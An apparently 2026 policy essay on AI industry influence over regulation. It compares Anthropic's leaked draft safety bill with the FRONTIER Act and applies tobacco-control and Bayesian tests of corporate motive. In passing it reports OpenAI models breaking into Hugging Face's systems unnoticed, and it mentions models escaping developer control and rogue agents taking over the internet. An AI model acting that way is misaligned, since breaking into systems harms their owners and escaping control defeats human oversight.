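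Donations are better evidence of what people want than policy papers are, because they cost money. But Brockman gives as an individual, so his donations don't prove what OpenAI wants. Anthropic's gift supports rules that would bind Anthropic too, but it also suits a company that markets itself on safety.

### Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act

On 10 June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress to go well beyond SB 53. In its Advanced AI Framework, it called for mandatory independent safety tests and legal authority for the government to block or delay releases that pose catastrophic risks (Quartz, 2026). Amodei's essay on the same subject, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who takes a day to say hello while an army cuts down his forest.

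The framework would cover companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (陈, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, counts only OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI as qualifying. 陈 thinks that such rules favour companies already in the market, because they can adapt most cheaply. This concern applies less to Anthropic's thresholds than to Altman's licence, because under the thresholds a newcomer has no duties until its AI revenue or research spending is very large.

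Anthropic had several reasons to publish when it did. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and fighting the Pentagon in court over its blacklisting as a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Congress was also negotiating an override of state AI laws. Anthropic urged it not to block state rules without first passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, as The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations till federal standards* (2026) reports.

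Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill to override state laws before persuading Lori Trahan. According to LawAI, a legal research group, Trahan wrote that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her. Their June draft would have overridden state laws on model development for three years and required companies to report mass layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*.

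On 23 July they introduced a separate bill on frontier models, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Two more members from each party joined them (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill is in committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and a developer's duties grow with its size. Anyone who releases such a model must publish a report on it. Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and taken in more than $50 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an auditor every year. Only those that have spent at least $10 billion and taken in more than $5 billion need a licensed third-party evaluator. A company that spends $2 billion a year on AI,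 or $6 billion over three years, would not need one. Anthropic's framework has stricter coverage and would require that company to undergo independent tests.

### Slowing down together

In his essay "We must pace the frontier", published on 12 September, Amodei warned that rogue AI agents could take over the internet within six months unless development slowed. According to 陈, he proposed putting outside evaluators inside the companies, having the leading companies adopt common safety rules, and having governments cooperate across borders. The Associated Press reported that he also asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss safety. Altman said safety work did not have to wait for a waiver.

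On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok chatbot. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported.

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they sell, because customers then pay more or get less. A subscriber could argue that delaying better models leaves her with a worse product for the same monthly fee. The plaintiffs' main difficulty is proving an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that alleging similar behavior is not enough, since each company may have acted for its own reasons. Amodei and Altman had also disagreed in public about how to proceed.

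Companies take a much smaller legal risk when they lobby together for a restriction than when they privately agree to one. In the 1950s a group of railroads ran a publicity campaign against truckers, partly through organisations that looked independent, to win laws restricting heavy trucks. The Supreme Court ruled in the *Noerr* case in 1961 that competitors may lobby together for a law, even if their aim is to hurt a rival. AI companies could therefore jointly ask Congress to make every developer delay a dangerous model, but a private agreement to do the same thing might be illegal. This gives them a reason to prefer legislation to voluntary coordination, and to want to help write it.

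### The draft bill and the FRONTIER Act compared

Anthropic had already been giving congressional offices a draft bill when Politico published it on 16 October. Politico's account of the lobbying came from three people who knew about it, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). A company spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it represented the June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

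Journalists have described the draft's main terms, among them Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. They compare with the text of the FRONTIER Act as follows:

| Matter | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate | Organisations that register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves | Organisations that Commerce licenses after finding them independent of the AI industry |
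| Who pays the evaluator | The developer may, if payment doesn't depend on the result | The developer hires the evaluator, under conflict-of-interest rules that Commerce writes |
| Who can block a model | A federal judge, if Commerce petitions for it | The secretary of commerce |
| Size of the danger | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Source of the danger | A biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control | These, plus chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and serious crimes that a model commits without human oversight |
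| What Commerce must show | A foreseeable and imminent risk, which the judge assesses "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators | An imminent risk, by preliminary determination at first and by written finding for a longer order |
| Other federal officials | None may suspend a model | None, including the president, may restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk |
| Later rules | Commerce has no power to set standards | Commerce sets minimum requirements for safety frameworks and evaluators, and reviews those for frameworks every year |
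| State laws | Override on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports; states also may not suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Override on the same three subjects; state attorneys general may help to enforce the Act |
| Security and containment | Specific provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research | Developers describe how they protect model weights and handle incidents, subject to Commerce's minimum requirements |
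| Reporting serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent danger to life |

Some of the criticism of Anthropic's draft applies to both bills. They use the same casualty and damage figures, which come from California law, and 陈 writes that no publicly known AI incident would have met the draft's threshold. Both would also prevent federal officials from stopping a model by other means. The bills differ most on the evaluators, the judge and the power to make rules later.

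### Who checks the evaluators

Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects that, without a licence requirement, auditors would compete to sell "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". A developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator has a reason to pick a lenient one.

The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because developers would still choose and pay their evaluators. Under the Act, an evaluator loses its licence if a model it approved turns out to lack adequate protection against catastrophe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. It must also send its reports to Commerce and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer can't soften a report before officials read it. But the Act protects licensed evaluators from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, unless their own wilful misconduct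 caused the catastrophe. Losing the licence is therefore the main penalty for careless work, and Commerce might hesitate to impose it if only two or three organisations were qualified.

There is good evidence that the payment arrangement matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors by chance, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then cut their pollution. Neither AI bill assigns evaluators this way, although Commerce could probably move closer to it through its rules under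 the FRONTIER Act.

### Who can stop a model, and how fast

If an evaluator concludes on 1 March that a model already on sale could help someone make a biological weapon, either bill gives it 72 hours, until 4 March, to notify Commerce. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary can order the developer to withdraw the model the day the notice arrives, without warning if the danger leaves no time for one. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the department must rule within 30 days of the request. The order expires by 18 April unless the secretary issues a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed. A court cannot review the order before then, except on constitutional grounds.

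Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would instead petition a federal court, and the model would stay on sale until the judge ruled. The judge would decide every question from scratch and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI objects that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market. Under the FRONTIER Act, a judge could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

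The judge's role matters most when the evidence is ambiguous, as the results of tests for biological and hacking risks often are. If experts thought there was a 30 percent chance that the model was dangerous, a judge who required danger to be more likely than not would refuse to block it. The secretary could block it and would only have to defend the decision as reasonable.

Calvin also thinks the draft would probably make it harder than it is today to get a court order restricting a frontier model, because it would stop states from suspending one over catastrophic risk. If he is right, the draft is weaker on this point than having no new federal law.

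### The case for limiting the government's power

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded publicly to the criticism and defended the judge's role. He wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse. He compared the court process to how federal agencies handle urgent workplace dangers.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gives it reason to worry that the government could abuse a broad power to stop models. A president who disliked a company could threaten to use that power, and the company might give in on some unrelated matter without any order becoming public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, adds that the government has already blocked a model in practice, Anthropic's Fable 5, in an ad hoc way that did lasting damage to relations with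 American allies.

A mistaken order could also be expensive. If a model earns $50 million a day, stopping it for 45 days costs its developer $2.25 billion, more than twice the damage that counts as catastrophic under either bill. But the bills also cover much larger catastrophes. A 1 percent chance of a $1 trillion disaster has an expected cost of $10 billion, and winning in court later would not undo it. For this reason, Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that the government should be able to take a model down first and debate the decision afterwards. He takes the danger of abuse seriously and would address it with a formal procedure that the company can quickly challenge.

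The FRONTIER Act already has several protections of this kind. The secretary must explain a final order in writing, notify Congress of any order within three days, and lift the order once the danger has passed. The ban on other routes explicitly covers the president, and a developer can sue over any action that breaks it. But the ban covers only actions that officials base on imminent catastrophic risk, so an administration that wanted to punish a company could give a different reason. It could do the same under Anthropic's draft by relying on national security powers, which Cimino says the draft leaves in place.

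### Rules that cannot change

Anthropic's draft gives Commerce no power to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Stronger federal rules would need another act of Congress, and states could not pass their own on the subjects the bill takes over from them. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, argues that a federal law overriding many state safety laws should at least be able to develop over time.

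The omission is odd because the company's chief executive compares Congress to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings*. Hashim notes that Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, has said AI might become able to improve itself without human help as early as next year. If Clark were right, Congress would have to amend the law within months.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department update its rules. The Act is flawed, however, because the department could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. If training becomes twice as efficient every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched in three years by one that takes 1.25 × 10²⁵, which the Act would not cover. The newer model would still be above the threshold in Anthropic's June framework.

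### State laws, security and containment

Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, according to Hashim. Both would leave child safety laws to the states. The override in the June draft lasted three years, but the FRONTIER Act's has no end date, so supporters of state regulation would give up more than they first expected. In return they would get a regulator with power to make rules. Under Anthropic's draft they would give up slightly more than under the FRONTIER Act and get much less.

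Hashim considers Anthropic's draft better than the FRONTIER Act on security, on what happens when a company fails to contain a model, and on AI that automates AI research. OpenAI's experience shows why these subjects matter. The company did not notice for a week that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The FRONTIER Act would not have penalised this delay as late reporting, because its reporting deadline starts when the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has happened. A duty to contain models addresses the failure to contain them. Companies know better than legislators where their own security is weak, which may be why Anthropic's draft is strongest on these subjects.

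### Anthropic's explanations

Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see what the framework might look like as a bill, and that Anthropic had shared the draft with a few of them. The draft left out some of what the company wanted, partly because the ideas in Amodei's September essay were too new to turn into legal language.

He said Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override state laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. He promised to rewrite the draft so that states clearly kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut a model down. He also conceded that it was probably time to reconsider the casualty and damage thresholds. He defended including some override, saying that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't limit regulation elsewhere. His description of the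 bargaining is fair, and Obernolte had wanted an override from the start.

Mowshowitz accepts that nobody circulates an ideal bill, but he objects that a company's draft becomes the starting point for negotiation. If the most safety-minded developer opens with weak terms, legislators who want stronger ones have to argue against that developer as well as the rest of the industry.

Anthropic already has influence in Congress. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune have been working on a separate AI safety bill, and AI companies and advocacy groups commented on the text before the public could see it, Semafor reports. Disagreements with Anthropic put the senators' agreement on hold, according to Newsquawk (2026), which relayed a report by Punchbowl News. It is unclear from that account whether Anthropic wanted a stronger or weaker bill.

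On 30 November, the day Anthropic announced its six-week delay, Amodei published the second part of "We must pace the frontier". He described five kinds of regulation he wants for every frontier developer and noted that Anthropic had voluntarily adopted some of them. The proposals got a chilly reception outside the company, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

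A week later Amodei acknowledged mistakes over the draft bill. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports him saying that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that his team had gone beyond what he intended, and that he had not read it himself. In October the company's spokesperson had called the same text "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Amodei may well be describing an honest failure of supervision, but if his account is right, his essays are a poor guide to what Anthropic's staff offer to Congress.

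### Research on industry influence over AI rules

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States. The experts mostly feared that it would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily over others. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy, 10 influence over academic research, and 9 companies' management of information. A company that gives legislators a draft bill is both setting the agenda and advocating. The interviews predate the 2026 bills and record impressions, so they show which kinds of influence worry informed people but not how often each kind succeeds.

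*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that safety techniques can themselves influence the law. When companies develop the evaluations and alignment methods, regulators may come to rely on standards that the industry controls. Anthropic's evaluator clause would have this effect, since a law that requires tests without setting standards for them lets the companies and the evaluators they hire decide what the tests cover. On this account, a useful technique could also serve a pre-emption strategy, but Yew and Judge do not estimate how often this happens.

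Birhane and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of ways in which companies capture regulation and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common kinds were shaping public debate and getting around existing laws.

The count does not measure how far capture has gone. Journalists write about lobbying when there is a conflict or a scandal, so a sample of news articles will contain many cases whether lobbying is common or rare. Some instances, such as alleged breaches of privacy or copyright law, involve companies breaking rules rather than changing them. An article about a company's lobbying also rarely contains evidence that a law would otherwise have been stronger, which Carpenter and Moss would require.

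The amendments to SB 1047 come closer to meeting their standard, because anyone can compare Anthropic's letter with the changes that legislators made a few weeks later. People still disagree about where the public interest lay. Anthropic had argued that nobody yet knew enough about preventing AI catastrophes to write good standards into law, a position that was convenient for the company but also reasonable in 2024.

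## How to test whether a proposed remedy is meant to head off stricter rules

Lawmakers seldom know a company's private reasons when they vote. They can see its proposal and what it has supported and opposed in the past, and they know it stands to gain or lose. People disagree about how much that interest should count.

### Excluding the industry

Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty is the strictest approach that governments have adopted. It obliges governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests, as far as national law allows. In 2008 the treaty's parties agreed on guidelines for doing this, which they encourage one another to follow. The treaty had 183 parties in March 2026, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Overview of Key WHO FCTC Articles and their Guidelines for Implementation* (2026). The United States signed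 the treaty but never ratified it.

WHO's tobacco control guidelines (2013 edition) start from "a fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and public health, because tobacco is addictive and kills. They advise officials to deal with tobacco companies only when strictly necessary to regulate them, and in public where possible. Governments should reject voluntary codes offered in place of enforceable rules, youth education programmes run by tobacco companies, and bills the industry has drafted or helped to draft. Nobody who works for the industry should sit on a committee that sets health policy.

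Gilmore and colleagues want governments to treat alcohol, gambling and processed-food companies like tobacco companies. They argue that people misread Article 5.3 as a rule about a uniquely bad product. They say the conflict of interest arises because tobacco companies want to maximise profit, as other companies do, and the product only determines how much harm follows if a government ignores the conflict. They think any company whose profits a policy could affect should stay out while officials develop it, though officials may later consult the company about how to carry it out. They note that Britain has some of the most advanced tobacco policies in the world and follows Article 5.3 more closely than most countries. That fits their argument, but a government determined to regulate tobacco is also more likely to follow the guidelines.

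Taken literally, the principle proposed by Gilmore and colleagues would exclude companies from work on nearly every law, because nearly every law affects somebody's profits. It would have kept DuPont out of the talks on the ozone treaty, and it would keep makers of solar panels out of climate policy. Gilmore and colleagues can answer that governments lose little by excluding companies. A government can raise a cigarette tax without a cigarette company's help, and a company with useful facts can supply them when officials work out the details. This answer is convincing where officials already know what to do, but less so where the choice of rule depends on facts that only the company has.

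Exclusion is also hard to enforce. Gilmore and colleagues report that tobacco companies increasingly work through third parties and approach ministries other than health, where few officials know about Article 5.3.

### Ignoring who made the proposal

A law has the same effects whoever drafted it, so one could judge the text alone. Gardels comes close to this when he takes OpenAI's ideas seriously despite the company's interest in them. If people automatically distrusted any bill a company supported, a company could damage a bill it feared by endorsing it. Unions, campaign groups and evaluators hoping for contracts have interests too.

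Officials who judge only the text of a proposed rule can be misled, because the company chose which text to offer. Suppose there are ten ways to write a testing rule that look equally good to officials, but in practice the rules would catch between 30 and 90 percent of dangerous models, with an average of 60 percent. Officials who picked one at random could expect 60 percent. If a developer that knows the rules' weaknesses picks the one that suits it best, officials may get 30 percent while still expecting 60. They can miss this even if they read the text closely, because the difference only appears when people apply the rule.

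A company's motive for proposing a remedy matters most when the remedy is new and untested, as nearly all the AI proposals are. It matters less once outsiders can measure the results. For example, readers can check Cochrane's quit rates for e-cigarettes without knowing why a cigarette company sells them.

### Treating interest as evidence

One compromise is for officials to use what companies know without letting them choose the rule. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists tasks that only the developer could take primary responsibility for, such as monitoring for illicit requests and protecting models against manipulation. Officials who never spoke to developers would have to write rules for systems they had not seen.

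How much evidence companies contribute is a separate question. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from American federal agencies. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses cited less evidence than the others, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This weakens the claim that regulators cannot do without industry submissions. But the study counted only citations, and a developer's most valuable knowledge may be unpublished test results.

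Tran and colleagues also describe an analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. But other studies they describe found that businesses and other well-resourced groups had disproportionate influence on final rules.

The best argument against the middle course is that companies gain influence through their access to officials, as tobacco companies hoped to do when they promoted voluntary agreements. Officials can reduce this risk by asking companies for data instead of drafts and publishing what they receive.

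### Whether AI developers are like tobacco companies

Selling fewer cigarettes almost always improves public health, but a rule that simply cut the use of AI models would also do damage, because the models have large benefits. Oil and gas companies are a closer comparison for AI companies than tobacco companies are, because people need energy and the harm comes with it.

How much an AI developer's interest conflicts with the public's also depends on the harm. No developer wants its model to escape control or deceive customers, and OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The conflict over these harms is mostly about speed and cost, since a developer that takes more care may fall behind its rivals. The conflict over lost jobs is more direct, because employers buy AI partly to pay for less labour. Preventing all displacement would require a developer to give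 up some sales.

Some AI developers warn loudly about their own products, whereas tobacco companies spent decades denying the harm. These warnings invite regulation, which is a real burden, but they also advertise how powerful the product is. Salvaggio writes that OpenAI presents itself as a responsible steward while facing pressure from a coming share sale. Philip Morris International now concedes that cigarettes are harmful and still lobbies, so an admission of harm is weak evidence of how a company will respond to proposed legislation.

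Gilmore and colleagues argue that the product determines how much harm an unmanaged conflict of interest can do. If so, developers who say their product could cause a catastrophe are giving governments a reason to protect AI policy from industry influence more carefully than alcohol policy. But officials also need these companies' cooperation to find out what the models can do. Keeping developers off the bodies that set standards, while requiring them to hand over information, would meet both concerns better than excluding them entirely or letting them participate freely.

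### Seven checks on a proposal

**Does the remedy work when outsiders test it?** A good result is weak evidence of the company's motive, but how the company responds to a bad one is better evidence. A sincere company should change or drop a remedy that fails, while one that mainly wants to avoid a law has less reason to.

**Does it act on the product or on the user?** Lessons and optional settings help only those who take them up, so a useful question is how much harm they would remove if everyone did. The anti-litter campaigns would not have reduced the amount of throwaway packaging even if everyone had followed them.

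**Who verifies and enforces the remedy?** Chevron's shortfall in storing carbon dioxide at its Gorgon gas project is public because the law required the company to report tonnages, but it kept selling gas. Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, faced almost no penalty for failing to meet its standards.

**What rule would it displace?** A remedy can pre-empt a stricter rule only if there is a stricter alternative. The public then has to weigh the remedy's small, certain benefit against the rule's larger, uncertain one. Suppose a law would remove 100 units of harm and has a 50 percent chance of passing, for an expected reduction of 50 units. The remedy would remove 30 units if the law failed. If the remedy lowers the law's chance to 40 percent, the expected reduction is 58 units (40 from the law and 18 from the remedy), and the public gains. If it lowers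 the chance to 20 percent, the expected reduction is 44 units, and the public loses. The public breaks even at about 29 percent.

**Does the company oppose that rule?** Opposition is usually the best evidence of motive, if the rule is reasonable. Opposing a tax on cigarettes is stronger evidence than opposing a ban on a safer product while cigarettes stay on sale.

One test is who pays for the remedy. Cities paid to collect the drinks companies' containers, which left the companies with little reason to use fewer of them. Some remedies, such as unemployment insurance, have to be public, so it matters whether the company also supports a tax that would make it contribute.

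One test is whether officials can tighten the remedy later. Britain, for example, could extend its sugar levy to milk drinks once makers had shown that they could cut the sugar. A weak first rule does less damage if officials can strengthen it. It does more damage if it also forbids anyone else to act.

### How much a fact should change the verdict

Some answers distinguish a sincere company from one trying to head off a rule much better than others do. In an invented example, 100 of 200 companies want to pre-empt a law and the other 100 sincerely want to reduce harm. If we know nothing else about one of these companies, the probability that it wants to pre-empt a law is 0.5.

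Suppose that 80 of the pre-empting companies and 40 of the sincere ones back a weak bill. The sincere ones may think nothing stronger can pass. Then 80 of the 120 backers are pre-empting, so the probability that a company backing the bill is pre-empting rises to 0.67.

Suppose that 70 percent of pre-empting companies also oppose a stronger bill, compared with 20 percent of sincere ones. If the two facts are independent within each group, 56 of the 80 pre-empting companies do both, and so do 8 of the 40 sincere ones. The probability that a company doing both is pre-empting is then 56 out of 64, or 0.875.

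What matters is the ratio between the two chances. Each row here starts again from even odds:

| Fact about the company | Chance if pre-empting | Chance if sincere | Probability that it is pre-empting |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would profit from its own remedy | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| It warns the public about its product | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.43 |
| It backs a weak bill | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| It opposes a stronger bill | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.78 |
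| It backs a binding rule that would cost it a lot | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.20 |

The prospect of profit, which critics often cite, is weak evidence that a company's remedy is meant to head off stricter rules, because sincere companies also prefer remedies that make money. Backing a costly rule is strong evidence that a company is sincere, although most sincere companies in the example don't do it either.

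The independence assumption can easily fail. A sincere company might back the weak bill because it fears that officials would abuse a stronger one, and it would then oppose the stronger one for the same reason. If 16 of the 40 sincere companies, rather than 8, opposed the stronger bill, the probability would be 56 out of 72, or 0.78. The result also depends on the starting probability. On the original figures, someone who started at 0.2 would reach only 0.64, while someone who started at 0.8 after reading an industry's internal files would reach 0.97.

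A company's silence on a stronger bill is weaker evidence of sincerity if the company could be opposing the bill in private. Of the 120 companies that back the weak bill, 24 that are trying to pre-empt stricter rules and 32 sincere ones don't oppose the stronger bill, so the probability that a neutral company is pre-empting falls to 24 out of 56, or 0.43. But if half of all opposition happens in private meetings, another 28 pre-empting and 4 sincere companies will look neutral, and the probability for a company that looks neutral will be 52 out of 88, or 0.59.

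When the probability is high, lawmakers should look harder for what the proposal leaves out, but they need not reject it. The probability would have been close to 1 when American carmakers campaigned for seat belt laws, and those laws saved many lives.

### OpenAI's public wealth fund

OpenAI's April paper left open who would pay for the fund. Altman has since offered the government a 5 percent stake in OpenAI and proposed that other companies match it. The Fulcrum calculates that 5 percent stakes from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta would be worth around $800 billion. At a 4 percent return, that would pay each American adult about $120 a year.

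Senator Bernie Sanders wants a stricter alternative, a 50 percent tax on the shares of leading AI companies, according to Value the Markets' *OpenAI Proposes Public Wealth Fund to Share AI Profits with Americans*. If the tax covered the same six companies and their share prices held, the fund would be ten times as large and pay about $1,200. Share prices would probably fall, which would narrow the gap, but it would still be very large.

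Outsiders can't test the proposed fund because it doesn't exist. Alaska's experience shows that a government can pay a dividend for decades, but not whether this one would be big enough. The fund also wouldn't change the product or give displaced workers extra help. Someone who lost a $60,000 job to AI would get the same $120 as someone who got a raise because of it. Fortune (2026) adds that if the government owned shares, AI companies wouldn't necessarily pay for the disruption they cause.

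Who pays for a "public wealth fund" depends on how the fund gets its shares. If companies give the shares away, their existing shareholders pay. If the government buys them, taxpayers pay and the companies gain a large investor. People use the same phrase for both arrangements, so the difference is easy to overlook.

Contributions would be simple to verify, because anyone can count shares and a company could not quietly take back those it had handed over. In this respect the fund is better than most voluntary promises. Enforcement is the weak point because nothing obliges a company to contribute.

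Congress could also raise the contribution later or pass a tax after accepting the gift, so any pre-emption would come through politics. Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* quotes the Financial Times as reporting that the offer was meant to "secure good relations with the administration and address political blowback". A newspaper account passed on by an investor publication is much weaker evidence than the planning documents in the tobacco archives, but the motive it describes has little to do with lost jobs.

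A government that owned shares in AI companies would depend on the profits of companies it regulates. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) objects to public ownership because it entangles company profits with the public interest, an objection that applies to Sanders' plan as well as Altman's. A safety rule that cut the value of AI companies by 10 percent would cost an $800 billion fund $80 billion and an $8 trillion fund $800 billion. WHO advises government institutions to hold no financial interest in the tobacco industry, except where they manage a state-owned company.

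The evidence on OpenAI's motive is thin. Its offer is much smaller than the alternative, so it could serve the same purpose as backing a weak bill, but there is no clear record of OpenAI fighting a compulsory version, and its own paper suggests higher taxes on capital. Supporting a bill with a fixed rate would count strongly in its favour, and lobbying against one would count strongly against it. So far, the offer looks more like an incomplete remedy than a proven attempt to head off stricter rules.

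### Paid evaluators under Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft bill can be compared with the company's earlier advice. In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) warned of "evaluator shopping", in which developers look for the least demanding evaluator. It wanted the government to publish standards for evaluators and explore licensing them. It also suggested that agencies rate evaluators, that highly rated ones could be assigned to developers at random, and that evaluators could be paid from a common fund. The leaked October draft instead let evaluators certify themselves and let developers pay them.

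The Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors supports the June version, although no one has run such a trial with AI evaluators. Mowshowitz points out that the evaluator a developer picks would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company.

Cost can't explain the difference. Suppose five developers each pay an evaluator $10 million a year. If they paid that money into a common fund instead, they would spend the same amount and lose only the power to choose their evaluators. An omission that keeps a company in control but saves it no money is more suspicious than one that saves it a lot. There are innocent explanations, though. Anthropic had presented licensing and random assignment as options to explore, and its staff may have left out whatever was hard to turn into legal text.

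Evaluators examine the product, so the remedy applies to the source of the harm. But a bad report would change nothing by itself, because Commerce would still have to persuade a judge. Anthropic had listed court enforcement among its options in June, so requiring a judge's approval does not weaken its earlier position. It had also suggested temporary emergency orders that a court could later overturn. Those would have answered the complaint that a dangerous model stays on sale during the case.

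Lawmakers were already considering several stricter rules that an industry proposal could head off. The House discussion draft in June provided for licensed auditors, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, and the FRONTIER Act kept the licences. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that senators were discussing a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. The FRONTIER Act is not stricter on everything. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* criticizes it for dropping the June draft's whistleblower protections, which Anthropic's framework supports.

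Anthropic's record on those rules is mixed. Its June framework said Congress should override state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework, and the draft bill fails that test. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic has split from other technology companies over a bill that would make developers hire independent evaluators every four months. If Anthropic supported the bill, that counts in its favour, but less than it seems to, because the federal draft would have overridden state laws on outside evaluation.

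The dispute that put the senators' bill on hold could be the most useful evidence here. If Anthropic was asking for stronger tests, the proposed remedy is much less likely to be meant to head off stricter rules. If it was opposing a government power to block models, that motive becomes more likely, but the evidence is weaker than it seems because the company has its own reasons to fear that the government would abuse such a power.

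The draft does worst on the test of whether officials could tighten its rules. In June, Anthropic wanted an agency to review at least once a year which developers the rules covered, and accepted that the agency might need broader powers to keep the rules current. The draft gives officials no power to set standards, so a mistake in the evaluator clause would last until Congress corrected it.

The text alone gives lawmakers good reason to refuse this clause and ask for the June version. The company's motive is less certain, but the promised rewrite will provide evidence about it. Suppose a sincere company would restore the June safeguards with probability 0.8, and a company trying to head off stricter rules would do so with probability 0.4, since public criticism would push it to restore them too. After the company backed a weak bill, the probability that it was trying to head off stricter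 rules was 0.67. Restoring the safeguards would lower that to 0.5, and leaving them out would raise it to 0.86.

### Checks that nobody can yet answer for AI

The largest gap is in testing whether the remedies work. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's blueprint for federal AI rules and found that the blueprint's most important requirements depend on methods that don't yet exist. These include methods for evaluating severe risks, making different companies' reports comparable and carrying out third-party audits. If a law requires an audit before anyone knows how to do one well, the results will depend heavily on the evaluator's judgement, so it matters more who chooses the evaluator.

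Even the harm from lost jobs is hard to measure, so nobody can say how much of it a wealth fund would need to compensate for.

Researchers also lack evidence of private opposition. They can count comments on proposed rules, but they can't see most meetings and phone calls with congressional offices. AI laws will probably be in force well before anyone has an archive comparable to the tobacco files.

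Outsiders also depend on developers for access to the models. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). When a developer refuses access, evaluators can't answer the question about outside testing for its models.

Other checks need no new science, because anyone who reads a bill can see who pays the evaluator, who can block a model, and whether an agency may change the rules later. In Anthropic's case, the public could read the text only because somebody leaked it. Congress could disclose its contacts with the industry, a modest part of the tobacco guidelines, and publish the drafts that companies send to its members.
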